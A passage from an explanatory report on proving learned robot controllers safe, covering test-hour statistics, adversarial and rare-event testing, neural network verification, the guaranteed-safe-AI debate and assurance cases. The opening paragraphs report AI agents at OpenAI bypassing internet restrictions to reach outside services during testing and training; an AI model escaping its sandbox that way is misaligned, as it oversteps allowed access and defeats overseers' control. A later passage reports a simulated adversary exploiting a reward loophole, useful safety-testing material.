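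OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training aimed at deployment. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent again reached an outside service, and the company announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

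The July incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, but the September incident happened during a training run, so it is the clearest case of unsafe exploration. A company can stop a run and restore an earlier version of the model within minutes, but it cannot recall data that an agent has copied from somebody else's computer.

### What robotics could borrow

As in computer systems, reinstalling an earlier policy on a robot after an accident prevents a repeat but does not undo the harm. Several safeguards from computer systems are still useful for robots because they work before a command takes effect or limit what the policy can command.

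| Safeguard | What a robot would need |
|---|---|
| Second check of every command | A check on the robot itself that takes milliseconds |
| Unit tests for learned predictions | Known relationships, such as a longer stopping distance with a heavier load |
| A few settings tested in advance | A task that they can cover, such as driving with one of three speed limits |
| Switching the policy back on by hand | Someone who investigates the cause before doing so |
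| Release on a few machines first | Many hours of operation, and other protection for people nearby |
| Return to a default rule | A safe state that the robot can reach from wherever it is |
| Small violations during learning | A limit with room to spare, such as a conservative motor temperature |

The last three depend most on being able to undo a mistake or having time to correct it. For example, a cooling plant can run on its default rule indefinitely, but a humanoid robot may already be falling when it switches to its default.

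Version control is easier to transfer. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) applies it to learned robot skills by recording each version, allowing a return to earlier ones and requiring new ones to pass a test. At the chosen threshold, the test rejects 20 percent of sound versions, because a skill's success rate varies by chance between sets of trials. If results were independent, retesting rejected versions would reduce this to 4 percent, but a dangerous version with a 10 percent chance of passing a single test would then have a 19 percent chance of being accepted.

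Robot makers could also divide decisions by how easily someone can undo them. The warehouse robot could keep learning which aisle is fastest, since a bad choice wastes a minute, while its speed near people would change only in tested releases.

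## Testing and proving that a controller is safe

A company that tests every change to a robot's speed near people before releasing it has to decide how much testing is enough. The most direct evidence of safety is a long record of operation without a dangerous failure.

### How many hours without a failure

The earlier rule for ruling out rare faults follows from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $r$, a controller with exactly that rate must get through the test at most 5 percent of the time:

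$$e^{-rt} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

To show that a controller fails no more than once in a million hours, the highest rate allowed at performance level d, the team needs about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. A hundred robots running without pause would take 3.4 years to complete them. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, and with two failures to 6.3 million. A controller that averages one failure in 3 million hours is three times better than the target, but it still has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once during the 3-million-hour test.

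Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft and other systems where a fault can kill. Their example allows one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years. They also examined whether a program's reliability can be predicted from how quickly its faults disappear during debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

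Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*, using miles instead of hours. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars really were 20 percent safer than people, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can support a claim about injury rates.

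One company has since come close to the smaller distance. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. The company estimates the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50. This is strong evidence, though it comes from the company itself, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Results from a single city are weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, but at the human crash rate there would also be none about 30 percent of the time. Most importantly, Waymo collected these miles on public roads, many of them with paying passengers, so they don't show that a company could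 collect enough miles before release, which Kalra and Paddock doubted.

### What the count assumes

The formula assumes constant conditions, so even 3 million hours in a warehouse without ladders provide no evidence about safety around ladders. It also assumes failures are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can in the worst case lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

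Strictly speaking, retraining restarts the count of test hours from zero, because the new policy may fail in situations that the old one handled. A company that retrains every month would need about 4,100 robots running nonstop to collect 3 million hours for each version.

If a team has good reason to think a new policy is no worse than the old one, it can keep some of its evidence about the old policy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses this approach. Suppose the team is 95 percent sure that the old policy met the target and 90 percent sure that retraining made nothing worse. In the worst case, the 5 and 10 percent doubts add up, so the team can be only 85 percent sure that the new policy meets the target. More hours with the old policy could raise that to 90 percent at most, and any further gain would require evidence about the retraining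 itself.

Such estimates depend on what the assessors believed before the test. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore consider a collection of possible starting beliefs and use the one that gives the lowest probability of future operation without failure. This guards against overly optimistic assumptions, but it usually requires a longer test.

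### Searching for failures

Robots can accumulate hours much faster in simulation. As and colleagues trained with 8,192 simulated robots. With that many, 3 million hours would take about 15 days of simulated time. But most of those hours would contain nothing risky, and the safety record would come from a simulated warehouse, which may lack the real one's plastic wrap and glare. Several methods address the first problem by concentrating on dangerous situations.

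One way to test a controller is to train an opponent that tries to make it fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) used RL to teach a simulated pedestrian to collide with a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. The robot's controller was conventional, but the method requires only observations of the robot's behaviour, so it would work equally well on a learned policy. The pedestrian could turn and walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. It earned up to one point per time step for being close to the moving robot and between 100 and 200 points for a collision. Walking into a stationary robot, or into a moving one from behind, did not count as a safety flaw.

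The pedestrian soon found a loophole in its reward. It stepped in front of the robot, which triggered an emergency stop, then stepped back so that the robot started again, and repeated this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues fixed the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each attempt. In 24 of 27 test configurations, the pedestrian trained with this reward caused more collisions than one that moved at random, compared with 19 under the original reward. In one case it had learned to exploit a design error, a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners.

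The trained pedestrian found many more collisions than the random one, but hardly any more types. The team sorted the collisions into nine types, using features such as direction and speed. In the head-on test with the smaller scanner area, both versions of the trained pedestrian and the random one found five types each. The other four may be impossible in that test, or all three pedestrians may have missed them. The method also can't provide a failure rate, because the pedestrian, unlike real workers, is trained to get hit.

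*Rare-event sampling* does provide a rate. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a shelf on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the worker in 1 percent of those cases. A million ordinary simulated trips would produce about one collision. If the simulator instead makes a worker step out on every second trip, 20,000 trips produce about 100 collisions. Because it made the event 5,000 times as frequent, each collision counts for only 1/5,000:

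$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000}}{20{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The team gets a far more precise estimate from a fiftieth of the trips. But the estimate depends on knowing how often workers step out. If they do so once in 1,000 trips, the true risk is ten times the calculated risk. The method also misses any danger that nobody thought to make more frequent.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) generate test situations from a policy's experience. They run a trained policy 1,000 times and use a network to compress the camera images into a few numbers. In this compressed space, they draw a cautious boundary around the states that look safe and a more generous one outside it. The states between the two boundaries are doubtful, so they train the policy further from starting points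 that tend to lead there. They then use the number of violations to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run is unsafe.

The bounds narrowed from 11–41 percent to 9–18 percent for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48 percent to 10–15 percent for a cart balancing a pole. Ordinary training for the same number of extra episodes left the four-legged robot at 20–45 percent, so concentrating on doubtful states helped. These risks are still far above one failure in a million hours. If a run lasted a minute, a 9 percent risk would mean about five violations an hour. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that the runs they sample are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but any distribution shift breaks it.

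### Proving what a network can output

Testing examines one input at a time, while formal verification covers every input in a range at once. Suppose a tiny network sets the warehouse robot's speed $v$ from its distance $x$ to the nearest person, using two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad v = h_1 - h_2$$

The team wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 metre per second when a person is between 0.5 and 2 metres away. Over this range, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The speed can therefore be no higher than $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$, which is not good enough. The bound is too loose because it combines the highest value of $h_1$ with the lowest value of $h_2$, and these never occur at the same distance. Splitting the range solves the problem:

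| Distance | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2 m | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1.5 |
| 0.5–1.25 m | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1.25–1.625 m | 0.75 to 1.125 | 0.25 to 0.625 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| 1.625–2 m | 1.125 to 1.5 | 0.625 to 1 | 0.125 to 0.875 |

The last three rows cover the whole range and stay below 1, so the proof is complete. The team doesn't need to know that the real maximum is 0.5.

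Splitting takes a lot of computation when a network has many inputs. Lupu and colleagues' walking robot has 24 inputs. Cutting each one in half gives almost 17 million pieces, and cutting each into quarters gives 280 trillion. Verification tools avoid most of these splits by tracking how neurons depend on one another and splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, measured how loose the bounds can get. On one network, the output varied by about 0.009 over the full input range, but a leading tool of the time could only confine it to a range of 11, more than a thousand times as wide. Their own method runs the network on a few sampled inputs and takes the highest and lowest outputs. It was about five times faster on a standard benchmark. With 20 samples,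 it gave a range of 0.0063, which is too narrow, so an unsafe output could lie just outside it. They therefore offer the method as a way to compare policies that earn similar rewards, not as a proof of safety.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests verification tools on the same hardware. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round again compared the tools' speed and how well they cope with larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

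One of the best-known benchmarks is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that give aircraft steering advice to prevent collisions (MathWorks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, 2026). Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. A typical requirement is that the network must not report the airspace as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The VNN-COMP competition has also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but entrants only had to check whether small changes to a given picture could change its label.

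Robot policies are often larger than ACAS Xu. A walking policy with 48 inputs, 12 outputs and layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons has about 190,000 weights, 14 times as many as ACAS Xu, and VLAs have billions. VLAs also take camera images, which are a more basic difficulty than size. A verification tool needs a defined range of inputs to check, and nobody can write down the range of pixel values that corresponds to "a worker is in the aisle".

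A limit on a single command also gives little information about where the robot ends up. To work that out, a tool has to follow the policy and the machine together, using the bounds after each step as the input range for the next. Bounds that widen by 10 percent at each step are 117 times as wide after 50 steps, which is five seconds for the warehouse robot. Closed-loop studies therefore use small networks and short periods. In one common benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the tool has to prove that the car keeps a safe distance from the one in front for five seconds.

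### Faults in the surrounding code

A proof about a network or a control formula applies to the real robot only if the software implements that network or formula correctly. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers in 141 open-source robotics projects. Only one used RL, but the filters and fallbacks used with RL are usually conventional code, like the other 183 controllers.

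Most of the controllers followed textbook designs, and the weaknesses were in how programmers had implemented them. Control theory often assumes that a controller acts continuously or at fixed intervals, but the programs mostly left the timing to the surrounding software and did not check it. Chur and colleagues found an explicit limit on calculation time in only one of the 21 controllers that plan ahead by solving an optimisation problem, as a predictive filter does. If a filter designed to run every 0.1 seconds is delayed to 0.3 seconds, the warehouse robot travels 45 cm between checks instead of 15 cm, which may use up the filter's margin.

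Fifty-one of the projects contained no evidence of testing. Simulation was the most common test, with 78 cases, but developers mostly judged the robot's behaviour by eye. Eighteen projects had unit tests, typically for basic functions such as loading settings correctly. Chur and colleagues found no tests of how a controller behaves over time. Commercial robots may be better tested, and developers may have run tests that left no trace in the published code. Still, a team that relies on a proof should test its timing assumptions on the actual robot, for example by overloading the computer.

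### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to make proofs the main basis for trusting AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme along these lines at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

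For the warehouse robot, the world model would describe brakes, floors and how people move. The specification might allow at most one harmful collision in a million hours. A proof would cover situations that never came up in testing. After each retraining, a computer could look for a new proof, so the team would not need another 3 million hours of operation.

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols rather than the physical world, where harm happens. Models of that world are approximations, and nobody can measure its current state in full detail. Many of the worst dangers, such as those that depend on human biology or behaviour, have no adequate model. In the warehouse, a model in which people only walk or run does not cover a worker who falls off a ladder into the robot's path.

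The statistical problem can also apply to the model's assumptions. If the proof assumes that the floor almost never gets more slippery than a stated limit, someone has to show how rarely it does, and supporting a claim of once in a million hours again takes about 3 million hours of observations.

Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can allow for everything within wide bounds, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, it can assume that a worker may run at 3 metres per second in any direction. They add that a monitor can compare events with the model while the robot works, and hand control to a fallback when the two don't match. They also point out that engineers already use imperfect models to design bridges and aircraft, and add margins to cover the errors.

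These replies are convincing for braking but much less so for recognising people. Engineers can measure stopping distances and add a margin, and these measurements remain valid when the policy changes, whereas tests of the whole robot would have to be repeated. But wide bounds on human movement again make the filter overcautious in a busy aisle, and a monitor that uses the policy's camera has the same blind spots. A rule against handing over a knife blade-first would need mathematical definitions of "knife" and "hand over" in terms of what the cameras record.

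### Assurance cases

In practice, neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so engineers combine them in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims, supports each with evidence and lists the assumptions. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used such arguments for decades, and UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires one.

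| Claim about the warehouse robot | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely drives dangerously towards people | Trial operation, and an adversary in simulation | The test sites resemble the customer's |
| The protective stop works when needed | Certified scanner and repeated stop tests | People are within the scanner's view |
| The robot stops in time | Braking tests on wet and dry floors | The load stays below 200 kg |
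| The software carries out the design | Code review and timing tests | The operator installs only approved versions |

Testing the policy and the protective stop separately takes much less time than testing them together. Suppose the policy drives the robot dangerously towards someone once in 1,000 hours and the stop fails once in 10,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, both occur together once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million hours without an accident, whereas demonstrating the two rates separately takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous approach and 30,000 successful stops, although the combined confidence may then be as low as 90 percent. If the retrained policy doesn't change the conditions under which the stop has to work, the team has to repeat only the 3,000 hours, which 100 robots can do in 30 hours.

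A common cause can invalidate this calculation, as with a policy and a monitor that share a camera. If it disables the stop in 1 percent of the dangerous approaches, the combined failure occurs about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times more often than calculated. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that no feasible experiment can show that separately written backup programs fail independently at such low rates. An assurance case puts the assumption of independence in writing so that a reviewer can challenge it, though it can't remove the doubt.

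A poor assurance case can also do harm by making people feel safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A robot maker with a long record of operation could easily make the same mistake. It can reduce the risk by having people outside the project look for flaws in the argument, and by deciding in advance which observations would refute each claim. For example, if the protective stop fails twice in its first 10,000 uses, the robots should slow down until engineers find out why.
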